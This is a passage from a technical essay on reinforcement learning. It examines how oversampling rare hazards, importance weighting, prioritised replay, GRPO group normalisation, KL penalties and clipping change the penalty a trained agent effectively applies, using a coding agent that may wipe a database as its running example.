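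How developers choose a penalty matters too. Eight of the teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error, repeatedly training an agent, watching it and adjusting the numbers. A penalty chosen this way already reflects the training mix. If the coding agent's developers settled on 50 because it produced sensible behaviour with 10% hazards, they tested and liked an implied penalty of 55,550, and the 50 was never their estimate of the harm. Adding importance weights afterwards would cut the implied penalty by a factor of 1,111. Before correcting a mix, developers need to know whether someone tuned the penalty on it.

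### Correcting part of the way

Developers who want an implied penalty between the two extremes can raise the importance weights to a power b between 0 and 1. Full correction divides the odds of a hazard in training by k. Partial correction divides them by k to the power b, which leaves a multiplier of k to the power 1 − b. So

implied penalty = L × k^(1 − b)

With b at 1 this is the stated penalty, and with b at 0 it is k times the stated penalty. To reach a chosen penalty S between the two, solve for b:

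b = 1 − ln(S / L) / ln(k)

For the team that settled on 5,000, S / L is 100. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.605 and that of 1,111 is 7.013, so b is about 0.343. Each hazardous episode then gets a weight of 0.001 to the power 0.343, or about 0.093, and each harmless one a weight of about 1.04. The 5,000 hazardous episodes in the run count as 467 and the 45,000 harmless ones as about 46,700, so the agent learns as if hazards made up 1% of the mix.

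The next table shows how different exponents change the agent's choices. It includes the database called "main", whose true odds of being irreplaceable are about 1 in 1,000.

| Exponent b | Implied penalty | No cue | Database called "main" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55,550 | Ask | Ask |
| 0.343 | About 5,000 | Run | Ask |
| 0.5 | About 1,670 | Run | Ask |
| 1 | 50 | Run | Run |

An exponent b of 0.5 reduces the implied penalty by 97%, even though it sounds like half the correction. An exponent of about 0.25 is enough to stop the agent asking when it has no cue. Choosing b because it looks moderate is no better than choosing the hazard rate for convenience.

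Writing 5,000 into the reward and correcting fully is a simpler way to get the same best policy. Partial correction is mainly useful when developers can't change the reward, or when full weights make learning too unstable.

### A formal case: replaying surprising experiences

Prioritised experience replay is the case where researchers have most fully worked out the consequences of counting something in both the sampling and the loss. Many reinforcement learning algorithms store an agent's past steps and train on them repeatedly. A neural network learns to predict the return of each action, and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest predicted return. After each step, the algorithm compares the prediction with a target, which is the reward received plus the network's estimate of what follows. The difference between the two is the temporal-difference error, δ.

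Prioritised replay picks steps with large errors more often, on the theory that the network has most to learn from them. It draws each step with probability proportional to |δ|^α, where δ is the step's error and α sets how strongly the error's size affects that probability. It then applies partial correction by multiplying the step's influence by its importance weight raised to a power β, where β corresponds to b.

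Theorem 1 of Fujimoto and colleagues shows how to translate such a scheme into ordinary sampling. Take a loss L₂ and draw each step i with a probability proportional to some priority prᵢ. Let λ be the average priority. The expected update is the same as that of another loss, L₁, with every step equally likely, if for every step

∇L₁(δᵢ) = (prᵢ / λ) × ∇L₂(δᵢ)

where ∇ stands for the gradient, the push that the loss gives to the network's prediction. The proof is one substitution. Averaging the right-hand side over all N steps gives the sum of prᵢ × ∇L₂(δᵢ) divided by the sum of the priorities, which is exactly the average push under prioritised sampling.

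The usual loss is the squared error, whose push is proportional to the error. A step with ten times the error already pulls ten times as hard. Prioritised sampling multiplies this by |δ|^α, and the importance weights multiply it by |δ|^(−αβ). The total push is proportional to |δ|^(1 + α − αβ), which is the push of a loss that raises the error to the power

2 + α − αβ

When β is 1, training minimises the squared error, as intended. With any smaller β, it minimises a higher power of the error, because the size of the error counts once in the loss and again in the sampling. Minimising the squared error leads to the average outcome, which the agent needs for its decisions, while minimising a higher power leads to a value closer to the extremes.

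Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof (2026), in *Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay*, tested a case simple enough to work out by hand. A safe action always gives a reward of 2. A risky action gives 100 one time in a hundred and otherwise nothing, for an average of 1. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.4, the error is raised to the power 2.36, and the value that minimises it for the risky action is about 3.3. An agent that learned this value would choose the worse action. In the experiment at those settings, prioritised replay averaged 0.95 less reward per try over training than a version that removed the distortion, nearly the whole difference between the two actions. With β at 1, the gap disappeared.

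Rare losses cause the opposite mistake. The same researchers altered the rewards in five simple video games during training. Whenever the agent scored, there was a 2% chance of losing 30 points, and a small bonus the rest of the time kept the average unchanged. The rewards already included the rare loss in full, so prioritised replay counted it again by sampling it more often. At a power of 2.36, a point that is really worth 1 comes out slightly below zero, so scoring no longer looks worthwhile. In the submarine game Seaquest, ordinary replay averaged 26.7 over training and prioritised replay 2.1, although the two had been competitive on the unaltered game. Prioritised replay also did far worse in three of the other four games, but not in Breakout.

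Prioritised replay chooses which situations to practise and, within each situation, favours the most surprising outcomes. Their remedy still picks a situation and action by priority, but then draws at random from everything that has happened there. In Seaquest this brought the average back to 25.1.

Developers of the coding agent could do something similar by filling the mix with databases called "main" while keeping irreplaceable ones at their true rate of about 1 in 1,000. The agent would then get more practice on ambiguous cases and learn the correct odds for that name. But 50,000 such episodes would contain only about 50 hazards, compared with 5,000 in the enriched mix. The developers would also have to know which episodes look alike to the agent. In the video games, the researchers had to approximate this with a separate network that grouped similar screens.

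Fujimoto and colleagues removed the double count by changing the loss instead. They used the Huber loss, in which all errors above 1 produce gradients of the same size, and accounted for the greater importance of larger errors by sampling them more often. This resembles giving the coding agent a stated penalty of 1 and a training mix with about 0.5% hazards. They also proved that, among all combinations of loss and sampling with the same expected update, the update is least noisy when every error produces a gradient of the same size and only the sampling rates differ. The proof concerns value predictions, but it suggests an advantage to representing severity in the training mix, as long as it isn't in the reward as well.

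For comparison, a second version sampled every step equally and treated steps differently only in the loss. The two versions performed about equally well on five simulated robots. On the hardest, a humanoid, the standard algorithm scored about 6,440, and adding ordinary prioritised replay lowered this to 5,630. The version with adjusted sampling scored 7,860 and the one with only an adjusted loss scored 8,270, a difference within the margin of error. The gain on the humanoid came from fixing the objective, and the choice of samples added nothing.

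Results on ten Atari games were different. Adjusted sampling beat ordinary prioritised replay in nine of them, with an average gain of 53%, while adjusting only the loss did worse than prioritised replay in six. Rewards in some of these games are rare or come late, so sampling the informative steps more often helps in a way that changing the loss cannot. Rare hazards are more like the Atari games in this respect.

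*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) describes a driving agent whose objective accounts for severity in more than one place. Its reward gives 25 for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Under the reward alone, three safe arrivals would offset five collisions with pedestrians. But the agent also has to keep a separate measure of risk, based on the probability of a collision and the harm it would do, below a fixed limit. Applying Knox and colleagues' test to the reward alone would badly underestimate how severely the whole objective treats collisions.

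Li and Okhrin then added prioritised replay because the risk measure was close to zero most of the time. They raised β towards 1 during training so that the sampling bias would fade. On 75 unseen traffic scenes, under the strictest limit, the average risk to other road users was 0.071 with prioritised replay and 0.165 without it. The results varied widely between scenes, but they suggest that extra practice on dangerous moments can help even when developers intend to correct for it by the end of training.

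### Cautious estimates and cautious values

American regulators faced a version of this problem in the 1980s, when they deliberately used high estimates of cancer risk to err on the side of safety. Nichols and Zeckhauser objected in *The Perils of Prudence* that each assumption seemed prudent, but their effects multiplied. The Environmental Protection Agency might assume that a factory ran at full capacity, that the weather kept its fumes near the ground, and that someone spent a whole life outdoors at the most polluted spot. It then took its animal data from the most sensitive species. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and an assessor doubles each one, the estimate is 32 times too high.

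Officials then decided how much to spend on reducing the risk, often without knowing how far the estimate exceeded the likely value. Any special concern they had about cancer added to the caution already built into the estimate. Nichols and Zeckhauser argued that if people dread cancer more than other causes of death, policy should give more weight to preventing it, but the estimate of how often it occurs should stay unbiased. They compared this to choosing a reading programme. Someone who cares most about weak readers should give their progress more weight without exaggerating how well the programme works for them.

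In agent training, the estimate corresponds to the hazard's frequency and the value to the stated penalty. By their reasoning, a team that wants a penalty of 5,000 should write it into the reward and sample the hazard at its deployment frequency. Both methods lead to the same choices, but a colleague can read and dispute a penalty written into the reward, and is much less likely to notice one implied by a sampling rate. The Mercatus Center (2012) made the same complaint a generation later, arguing that federal risk assessments still contained policy choices that science could inform but not settle.

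When the true frequency of a risk is unknown, Nichols and Zeckhauser advised averaging the possible values, weighted by how likely each one is. If there is a 90% chance that a risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 10,000, they would use 1.9 in 100,000 rather than the higher figure or the more likely one. Developers who are unsure how often a hazard occurs could calculate their importance weights from such an average.

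The director of health standards at the US workplace-safety agency argued in Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?* that Congress might be wrong to call risk experts overcautious. A list of cautious assumptions doesn't prove that an official estimate is too high, since the assessment can also leave dangers out. In Nichols and Zeckhauser's own account of leaded petrol, for example, the estimate of heart-disease deaths covered only white men aged 40 to 59, because the best data came from them. Similarly, developers may oversample the hazards they thought of and leave the ones they overlooked out of the training mix.

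Uneven caution does harm even if the average level is about right. Nichols and Zeckhauser imagined two chemicals, one twice as dangerous as the other. If regulators overestimate the worse one by a factor of two and the milder one by a factor of ten, the milder one looks 2.5 times as dangerous as the worse one, so they restrict the wrong chemical.

An agent trained on several hazards can end up in the same position. Suppose its developers consider leaking a password twice as bad as deleting a database and set the penalties at 100 and 50. Deletions are easier to stage, so the training mix multiplies their odds by 1,000 and the odds of leaks by only 20. The implied penalties are then 50,000 for a deletion and 2,000 for a leak, so the agent acts as if a deletion were 25 times as bad as a leak. Partial correction with an exponent of 0.5 reduces the penalties to about 1,580 and 450, which still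 makes a deletion count more than a leak. With a shared exponent, the leak has the larger penalty only if the exponent is above about 0.82. To make a leak count exactly twice as much as a deletion without changing the penalties or the mix, the developers would have to correct each hazard with its own exponent or correct both in full.

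## When do extra samples and larger penalties stop being interchangeable?

The implied penalty equals k times the stated penalty only if training maximises expected return, and many methods for training language models do something slightly different. They rescale the rewards, add other terms to the objective, or run until the network has fitted every example. Some of these changes make the size of the penalty irrelevant, and others make the number of samples irrelevant.

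### Group normalisation cancels the penalty

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is, according to Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, the dominant way to fine-tune language models without a second network that predicts rewards. It runs the agent several times on the same task and compares the rollouts with each other. A rollout's group-normalised advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

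Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / standard deviation of r

This number replaces the return in the policy-gradient update, so it determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of the rollout's actions.

Suppose eight rollouts start from the same hazard. One runs the command, for a reward of −51, and seven ask, for −1 each. The mean is −7.25 and the standard deviation is about 16.5, so the advantage is −2.65 for running the command and +0.38 for asking. If the developers raise the stated penalty from 50 to 5 million, the distance from the mean and the standard deviation grow by the same factor, and the advantages are still −2.65 and +0.38. (Some software uses a slightly different formula for the standard deviation, which gives −2.47 and +0.35.)

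When a group contains only two reward values, the advantages depend on how many rollouts got each one. An appendix to the 2026 paper *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* gives the scaling factor for rewards of 0 and 1 as 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of successes. One catastrophe among 64 rollouts would have an advantage of −7.9 because it is rare, regardless of how severe it is.

In a harmless situation where the agent runs the command in seven rollouts and asks a question in one, the rollout with the question has an advantage of −2.65. Training therefore discourages an unnecessary question exactly as strongly as it discouraged wiping the database.

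### What this does to an ambiguous cue

The consequence for ambiguous cues follows from a short derivation for the simplified coding agent. No experiment has tested it in this form. The derivation assumes that all rollouts in a group start from the same environment, so either all of them face the hazard or none do, and that the agent can't tell which. It also assumes two actions with one reward each, and no other terms in the objective.

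Let m of the G rollouts in a group run the command. In a hazard, the advantage is −√((G − m)/m) for running and +√(m/(G − m)) for asking. Averaged over the group, the update lowers the log odds of running by

√(m(G − m)) / G

In a harmless group with the same split, the signs reverse and the update raises the log odds by the same amount. With one rollout in eight on one side, the push is 0.33 in either direction. Since the agent can't tell hazards from harmless situations, every split is equally likely in both. If h is the share of hazards among training cases with this cue, the average push towards running is

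(1 − 2h) × average of √(m(G − m)) / G

This is positive when h is below one half, so the agent becomes cautious only if hazards make up more than half of the training cases with that cue.

In terms of odds, the agent asks when k times the true odds exceeds 1. This is the earlier rule with the stated penalty set to 1, so the implied penalty is k alone:

| Stated penalty | Hazards in training | Implied penalty, maximising expected return | Implied penalty, group normalisation |
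|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.01% | 50 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 10% | 1,111 | 1,111 |
| 50 | 10% | 55,550 | 1,111 |

When 10% of cases are hazards and no cue identifies them, an agent that maximised expected return would ask every time. An agent trained with group normalisation runs the command every time, because hazards are so rare in those cases. For the database called "main", 53% of the training cases are hazards, so the agent just barely learns to ask. With slightly less oversampling, it would learn to run the command.

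Full correction does damage here because only the extra hazards made harm count for more than inconvenience. It lowers the implied penalty to 1, so the agent runs the command unless a hazard is more likely than not in real use. For example, if a cue makes the true odds of a hazard 1 to 10, the corrected agent still runs the command, even though running it has an average loss of 4.6 and asking has a loss of 1.

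Importance weights have no effect if developers multiply the rewards by them before normalisation, because every rollout in a group has the same weight. The weight has to multiply the advantage or the loss instead. A team that wants an implied penalty of 5,000 also cannot get it by writing that penalty into the reward. It would have to set k to 5,000, which would put hazards in a third of all episodes.

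### Evidence that coefficients cancel

*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a closely related result for agents that forecast events. All rollouts in a group forecast the same event, so they share one unknown outcome, just as the coding agent's rollouts share one hidden hazard status. Proposition 2 shows that normalisation makes the agent learn as if each outcome's probability were divided by the spread of rewards under that outcome, then rescaled so the probabilities add up to 1. For the coding agent, the spread of rewards is 50 times larger in hazards than in harmless situations. The agent would therefore learn as if hazards were 50 times rarer relative to harmless situations, which exactly offsets the penalty of 50. The proof covers very large groups and scoring rules that reward honest probabilities, so it supports the derivation only by analogy.

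An earlier experiment found the same threshold of one half. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained a minimal model to predict how often the answer to a question was yes. The questions fell into 20 categories, each with its own true rate, and the model could answer with any whole percentage from 1 to 99. With GRPO, its predictions converged to 1% for every category with a true rate below one half and to 99% for every category above it. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, they were almost perfectly calibrated. A language model with 4 billion parameters showed the same pattern when predicting the results of gene-editing experiments. Its average calibration error was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it.

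The share of correct yes-or-no answers was nearly the same in both versions, because each answer depends only on whether the predicted probability is above or below 50%. A coding team that measured accuracy this way could miss the problem, because its agent needs to act on hazards with a probability of 2%.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested the cancellation on language-model agents. The agents did household tasks in a text-based simulation and got a small extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. Early in training, every attempt in a group often fails, so rewards differ only by the small amounts earned for predictions, and normalisation inflates these differences to full size. With the coefficient on the extra reward set to 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the largest advantages were about 7, 9 and 7, showing no trend. All three agents ended up predicting their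 surroundings almost perfectly but completing at most 1% of their tasks. Removing only the division by the standard deviation brought performance back to the level of an agent without the extra reward.

Wang's proof applies only when one term accounts for most of the spread in a group. If another term has a similar spread, the coefficient matters again. The coding agent meets the proof's condition because its hazard groups contain only two rewards.

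There is a good case for normalisation in other settings. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) showed that dividing by the standard deviation acts as an automatic step size, with larger steps on questions where the objective curves less. On school and competition mathematics, normalisation improved a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but at 7 billion the difference between methods was not statistically significant. Each question has one fixed correct answer, so every group for that question pushes the model the same way and normalisation affects only how fast the model learns. With an ambiguous cue, hazards and harmless situations push the same decision in opposite directions, so rescaling one relative to the other changes the behaviour the agent settles on.

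### Three rewards, or no standard deviation

The size of the penalty cancels exactly only when a group contains just two distinct rewards. Suppose that in a group of eight rollouts on a hazard, one wipes the database, four ask one question and three ask two, with a penalty of 1 per question. The advantages are −2.64 for wiping, +0.40 for one question and +0.34 for two. If the penalty for wiping rises to 500, they become −2.65, +0.381 and +0.375. The advantage for wiping is almost unchanged, but the difference between one question and two shrinks from 0.06 to 0.006. In a group where five rollouts asked once, three asked twice and none wiped the database, that difference would be about 2.

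Girgis and colleagues analyse this side effect in their Theorem 4.1. All the reward terms share one standard deviation, so increasing the weight on one penalty also reduces the effect of the others. They propose normalising each term separately and then adding them. *GDPO* (2026) proposes the same change. Under GRPO, two rollouts with rewards of 0 and 1 get the same advantages as two with rewards of 0 and 2. With separate normalisation, the first pair gets ±0.71 and the second gets ±1.41.

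For the coding agent, separate normalisation restores the stated penalty. Harm is one term, with a coefficient of 51, and asking is another, with a coefficient of 1. When one of eight rollouts in a hazard runs the command, the harm term contributes −2.65 × 51 to that rollout, and the asking term contributes +2.65 because it avoided a question. In harmless groups no rollout causes harm, so only the asking term remains. The push in a hazard is therefore 50 times the push in a harmless situation with the same split, as the designers intended. The ratio is exact because there are only two actions. Girgis and colleagues point out that separate normalisation does not preserve the original objective in general.

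If GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the average push towards running the command is proportional to (1 − h) − 50h, which changes sign at odds of 1/50. Ye and colleagues proved that subtracting the group's mean only multiplies this average by 1 − 1/G, or 7/8 with eight rollouts, so the direction of the update doesn't change. The implied penalty is again k times the stated one, and there is again a risk of counting the danger twice. Switching between the two versions of GRPO therefore changes the implied penalty on the enriched mix by a factor of 50, even if the reward and the data stay the same.

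Removing the standard deviation doesn't help if all the rollouts in a group do the same thing. If the agent runs the command 99% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight contain no rollout that asks. In a hazard, all eight rollouts in such a group wipe the database and get −51. Each reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero. A larger penalty can't change this, but sampling more hazards helps because more groups will include a rollout that asks.

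*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) proposes a remedy for uninformative groups that would make the size of the penalty matter again. It ranks tasks by the variance of their rewards and trains only on the top ones, keeping enough to account for a chosen share of the batch's total variance. This improved agents on planning, web navigation and code. In the coding example, though, a hazard group has 2,500 times the variance of a harmless group with the same split. With 10% hazards, the hazard groups would account for over 99% of the variance, so a filter set to keep 90% of it would typically discard every harmless group. The agent would then train only on hazards and learn to ask about everything.

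### The penalty for drifting from a reference model

Developers often penalise an agent for moving away from a reference model, usually the same model before reinforcement learning. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the standard objective as the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the agent's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

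For two actions, the best policy takes only a line or two to derive. Let q be the probability that the agent runs the command, q₀ the same probability for the reference model, and D the average reward for running minus the reward for asking, given the cue. The objective for this cue is

q × D − β × [q ln(q / q₀) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀))]

Setting its derivative with respect to q to zero gives

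odds of running = reference model's odds of running × e^(D/β)

In a clearly recognised hazard, D is minus the stated penalty. Suppose the reference model runs the command 99% of the time and β is 10, a high value that makes the effect easy to see. With a stated penalty of 50, the trained agent's odds of running the command are 99 × e⁻⁵, or about 0.67, so it still wipes the database 40% of the time. Doubling the penalty to 100 cuts this to 0.5%.

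Doubling the number of hazards would leave it at 40%. Each extra hazard adds both a reward and a penalty for drifting from the reference model, so the frequency multiplies both parts of the objective and cancels out. Without a reference model, the distinction between extra samples and larger penalties didn't matter, because any positive penalty made the agent ask whenever it was certain it faced a hazard.

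For an ambiguous cue, the training mix does matter, because D averages over hazards and harmless situations. Even then, extra samples and larger penalties are no longer equivalent. The next table compares two ways of getting an implied penalty of 55,550.

| Stated penalty | Hazards in training | Runs the command in a recognised hazard | Runs the command on "main" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.01% | 40% | 99% |
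| 50 | 10% | 40% | 88% |
| 55,550 | 0.01% | Almost never | 30% |

The last two rows have the same threshold, and in both the average reward favours asking about "main". The margin is larger in the last row, which does more to overcome the pull of the reference model. Adding hazards can never push the agent further than training on hazards alone would, whereas raising the penalty has no such limit.

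These figures apply if the network can treat each situation separately and training reaches the optimum. In practice, extra hazards make learning faster and can change behaviour in related situations. Some developers also train without the reference model. Ge and colleagues leave it out because recent studies of tasks with automatically checked answers found that removing it can speed up training and improve results.

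With group normalisation, even a larger hazard penalty stops working in a recognised hazard, because the advantages stay at −2.65 and +0.38 whatever its size. GRPO usually adds the drift penalty separately, at its full size, so developers would have to lower β or scale up the advantages to strengthen the rewards relative to it. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues sorted tasks into six groups by reward variance. The push from the rewards grew with the variance, but the push from the drift penalty and a related term for keeping the agent's output varied was the same in all six groups.

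### Clipping

Reward clipping replaces any reward outside a fixed range with the nearest value inside it, so that one extreme episode can't destabilise training. If the lowest allowed reward is −10, wiping the database scores −10 instead of −51. Asking still scores −1, so the stated penalty is effectively 9, and raising the penalty in the reward file has no effect. Extra hazards still multiply the penalty, so the enriched mix would have an implied penalty of about 10,000. If the lowest allowed reward is −1, wiping the database and asking have the same reward. The stated penalty is then effectively zero, and multiplying it by k still gives zero, so the agent won't learn to ask however many hazards are added.

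GRPO and similar methods also clip the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities to prevent large jumps in behaviour. Bereket and Leskovec varied the clipping limit between 0.2 and 0.001 and found no systematic bias in the predictions.

### Networks that fit all their training data

Importance weighting assumes that a model can't classify every training example correctly, so reducing some errors means accepting others. Large neural networks can often classify every training example correctly, which removes this tradeoff.

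In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) trained image networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 pictures of each. They weighted the loss by ratios from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the networks predicted the heavily weighted category more often. After 1,000 passes through the data, the loss weights had no clear relationship with the share of test images labelled as dogs. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, while models with the same loss weights but different random starting points agreed 78% of the time.

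Once the network classifies every example correctly, training can still reduce the usual loss by making the network more confident. The loss on each example falls roughly as e^(−s × margin), where s is the overall scale of the network's outputs and the margin is the example's distance from the decision boundary. A weight of 256 multiplies this loss by about e^5.5, which adds a fixed 5.5 to the exponent. As training continues, s grows without limit and the 5.5 becomes negligible. The nearest examples on each side eventually determine the boundary, regardless of their weights.

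Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that when a straight boundary can separate the categories, weights within fixed limits affect how quickly a linear model approaches its final boundary, but not where that boundary is. If the categories overlap, the weights do shift it. They also proved a similar result for a class of neural networks that separate their training data with very weak regularisation (a very small penalty on large parameters). Convergence can be extremely slow, at a rate of 1/log t after t steps, so the weights may still matter a great deal when developers stop training.

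A stronger penalty on large parameters limits s, and in Byrd and Lipton's experiments it restored some of the effect of the weights. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. The effect of the weights therefore depends on the strength of the parameter penalty, which is awkward for the developer because the two settings should be unrelated.

They also removed many of the images of one category. The network then predicted the other category more often, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. This suggests that adding thousands of new hazards to an agent's training could have a lasting effect, while the effect of the importance weights meant to cancel it fades.

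*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) repeated the main experiments on a smaller scale, with three random starting points per setting. Models trained with weights from 128:1 to 1:128 made similar predictions after about 230 passes through the training data. Penalising large parameters restored some of the weights' effect when the categories were the same size, but did not help when one had up to 16 times as many images as the other. On a simple dataset of two interlocking crescents, the weights kept their influence on a linear model, which could not separate the categories, but lost it on a small neural network that could.

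These classifiers went over the same data hundreds of times. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned a language model to recognise paraphrases. In the most heavily weighted versions, the share of predicted paraphrases took over 100 passes to settle, when three or four passes were normal. Reinforcement learning generates new rollouts throughout training, and a model can't use a truly ambiguous cue to separate hazardous cases from safe ones. So the results are a warning about long training on a small, fixed set of tasks rather than evidence that importance weights fail for agents in general.

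Repeating tasks carries a related risk. Once an agent has memorised a few dozen staged databases, the cue "main" is no longer ambiguous in training, though it still is in real use. From then on, neither k nor the stated penalty affects what the agent learns about the cue.

### Equal on average, but not equally noisy

Two training schemes can have the same average update and still behave differently, because each update comes from a small random batch. For example, a penalty of 50 in 0.01% of episodes gives the same average push from hazards as a penalty of 1 in 0.5% of episodes. But the average squared push, which determines the noise, is 0.0001 × 50² = 0.25 in the first case, 50 times the 0.005 × 1² = 0.005 in the second.

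*Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) shows how this noise can lead to a different solution. The paper uses a loss with two valleys, at −1 and +1, one for each of two groups of examples. The group at +1 made up 60% of the population, so its valley was deeper, but it made up only 10% of the sample. Reweighting therefore multiplied its updates by 6. With a learning rate of 0.5, each update from this group moved the model three times the distance to the bottom of the valley, so it landed on the far side, twice as far away as before. After a few such steps, the model escaped into the shallower valley at −1 and stayed there. When the examples were resampled to match the population, the model settled at +1.

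The effect also appeared in real data on bank customers, about one in nine of whom had signed up for a deposit account. The aim was to train as though half had. The measure was the chance that the model ranks a random customer who signed up above a random one who didn't. Over ten runs, this averaged 0.952 with resampling, 0.931 with reweighting and 0.928 with no adjustment.

In all these tests, reweighting made a rare group count for more, which produces a few very large updates. A high stated penalty at deployment frequencies does the same. Correcting an enriched mix is safer because the weight of 0.001 shrinks each hazard's influence, while harmless episodes count for only slightly more than before. With a stated penalty of 50, the average squared push from hazards falls to 0.00025, a thousandth of what it would be at deployment frequencies. The results of An and colleagues therefore support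 sampling hazards often, but they are only weak evidence against weighting them down afterwards.

### Events that never occur in training

A penalty affects an agent only through episodes in which the agent incurs it. Suppose the coding agent runs the command in 1% of hazards. A training run at deployment frequencies contains only about five hazards, so there is about a 95% chance that the agent never wipes a database. In a run with no wipes, a penalty of 50 and a penalty of 50 million produce identical updates. If hazards made up 10% of episodes, the agent would wipe a database about 50 times, and the penalty would affect the updates.

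If developers never stage a hazard, its training frequency is zero. No penalty can make up for that, and neither can an importance weight, which would require dividing by zero. The agent may still avoid the hazard if it resembles one from training. For example, an agent that has learned to ask before wiping a database might also ask before deleting a folder of backups. But how far that caution extends depends on which situations the network represents as similar, and the penalty set for deleting backups doesn't affect this.

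## What is the case for restoring deployment frequencies?

A developer stages a hazard often because the agent needs practice, and sets a high penalty because the harm is serious. Supporters of correction want to separate these decisions. They would sample hazards as often as learning requires, then correct the result so that the agent maximises its expected return at deployment frequencies. They would account for the severity of the harm in the reward, where colleagues can read and object to it.

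### Severity in a reward that people can read

Frank and colleagues wrote the reward for their telecommunications network in dollars. Building a link between two cities cost $500,000 a mile, and activating another fibre in it $30,000 a mile. During an outage, each unit of undelivered traffic cost $200,000 per mile per hour. A network engineer could check these figures against contracts and repair records without knowing anything about reinforcement learning.

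The simulator made each link fail about 27 times as often as in reality. Without the importance weights, the planner would have valued its network as though an hour of undelivered traffic cost about $5.4 million. That figure does not appear in the reward, so the engineer could not have disputed it.

The sampling rate that suits learning also tends to rise with the penalty. An estimate of an average is least noisy when each kind of outcome is sampled in proportion to its probability times the size of its effect. For the coding agent, the penalty for a mistake is 50 in a hazard and 1 in a harmless situation, so this rule multiplies the hazard's odds by 50. If the team doesn't correct for this sampling, the implied penalty is the square of the stated one, so 50 becomes 2,500 and 5,000 becomes 25 million.

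In many training runs the mix of environments also changes as the agent improves. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) describes how the mix then depends on the agent's learning history, so the objective changes during training. If a schedule raised the share of hazards from 1% to 10%, the coding agent's implied penalty would rise from about 5,000 to 55,550, even though no one edited the reward.

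### Weighting the updates

Frank and colleagues' algorithm keeps a running estimate of how much of a situation's value comes from rare events and how much from everything else. It sets the simulator's failure rate to the rare events' share of the total, within limits that ensure steps with and without rare events both still occur. It also gives every step its own importance weight.

Frank and colleagues proved that, under standard conditions, the estimates converge to the true values if the algorithm stores a separate value for every situation. If it uses a linear formula instead, the estimates converge to the answer the standard method would reach at the true rates. They tested the algorithm in an artificial world with ten ordinary states and one rare state, which came up with probability 0.001 and carried a huge reward. The standard method had larger errors even with 2,300 times as many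 steps. Another algorithm, which had access to and control over every probability in the world, did about as well as theirs, which controlled only the rate of the rare event.

Those proofs cover the evaluation of a fixed policy. *OFFER* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) extended the idea to an agent that is still learning, and removed the need to say in advance which events matter. It alternates between two updates. The first is an ordinary policy-gradient update, multiplied by the episode's importance weight. The second changes the sampling distribution, for instance of wind conditions in a helicopter simulator, to make the first less noisy.

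They proved that the policy converges to a local optimum of the true expected return if, among other conditions, the sampling distribution gives every possible episode some chance of occurring. The proof holds for any such distribution, and a poor choice only slows learning. For a developer, this is perhaps the best thing about the weights, because guessing 1 in 10 when 1 in 50 would have been better wastes computing time but does not change the agent's values.

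Ciosek and Whiteson tested OFFER on a standard problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. In 1% of episodes they shifted the landscape, which changed when the car should go forwards or backwards, and multiplied all penalties by 1,000. In one version, where the agent could tell which landscape it was in, the standard method learned the normal landscape but made little progress on the rare one, so its overall score barely improved. OFFER raised the rare landscape's share of episodes to about 80% and learned both landscapes.

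In the other version the cue was ambiguous, so the agent could not tell the landscapes apart and had to find one policy that balanced the two. OFFER raised the rare landscape to about 90% of episodes and again did much better overall. It learned the normal landscape more slowly at first but quickly caught up, because some of what it learned on the rare one carried over.

At 90%, k is 891. Without the weights, the agent would have looked for the best compromise as if the rare landscape's penalties were 891,000 times the normal ones, instead of 1,000 times.

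Ciosek and Whiteson describe their aim as risk-neutral, meaning they maximise the average return without any extra aversion to disasters. Developers who want such an aversion would have to build it into the reward or objective.

### Icy roads and redrawn outcomes

Earlier methods weighted the agent's updates, but Jiang and colleagues corrected the outcomes of its actions. A shifted mix of training situations matters only when the agent's observations leave a hidden condition uncertain, so the correction only has to keep the probability of that condition, given those observations, at its true value. How often the agent makes those observations can differ from deployment.

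The simplest way to do this is to let the training schedule control everything except the hidden condition, which always comes up at its true frequency. Jiang and colleagues call this naive grounding. In their fruit task, where the agent also had to kick down locked doors to move between rooms, the agent trained this way settled on the banana. An agent trained at true frequencies with no schedule plateaued at an average of around 1.0, against 3.0 for always choosing the banana, because it struggled to learn the rooms.

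They repeated the task with the apple correct 50% and 30% of the time. The further the true rate was from the break-even point of about 77%, the less harm the uncorrected schedule did, because a small shift in the mix could no longer change which choice was best.

Naive grounding works in the fruit task because the hidden condition has no effect until the last action. In the driving task, ice affects the car all the way round the track, so an agent that always sees ice at its true, low rate gets little practice driving on it.

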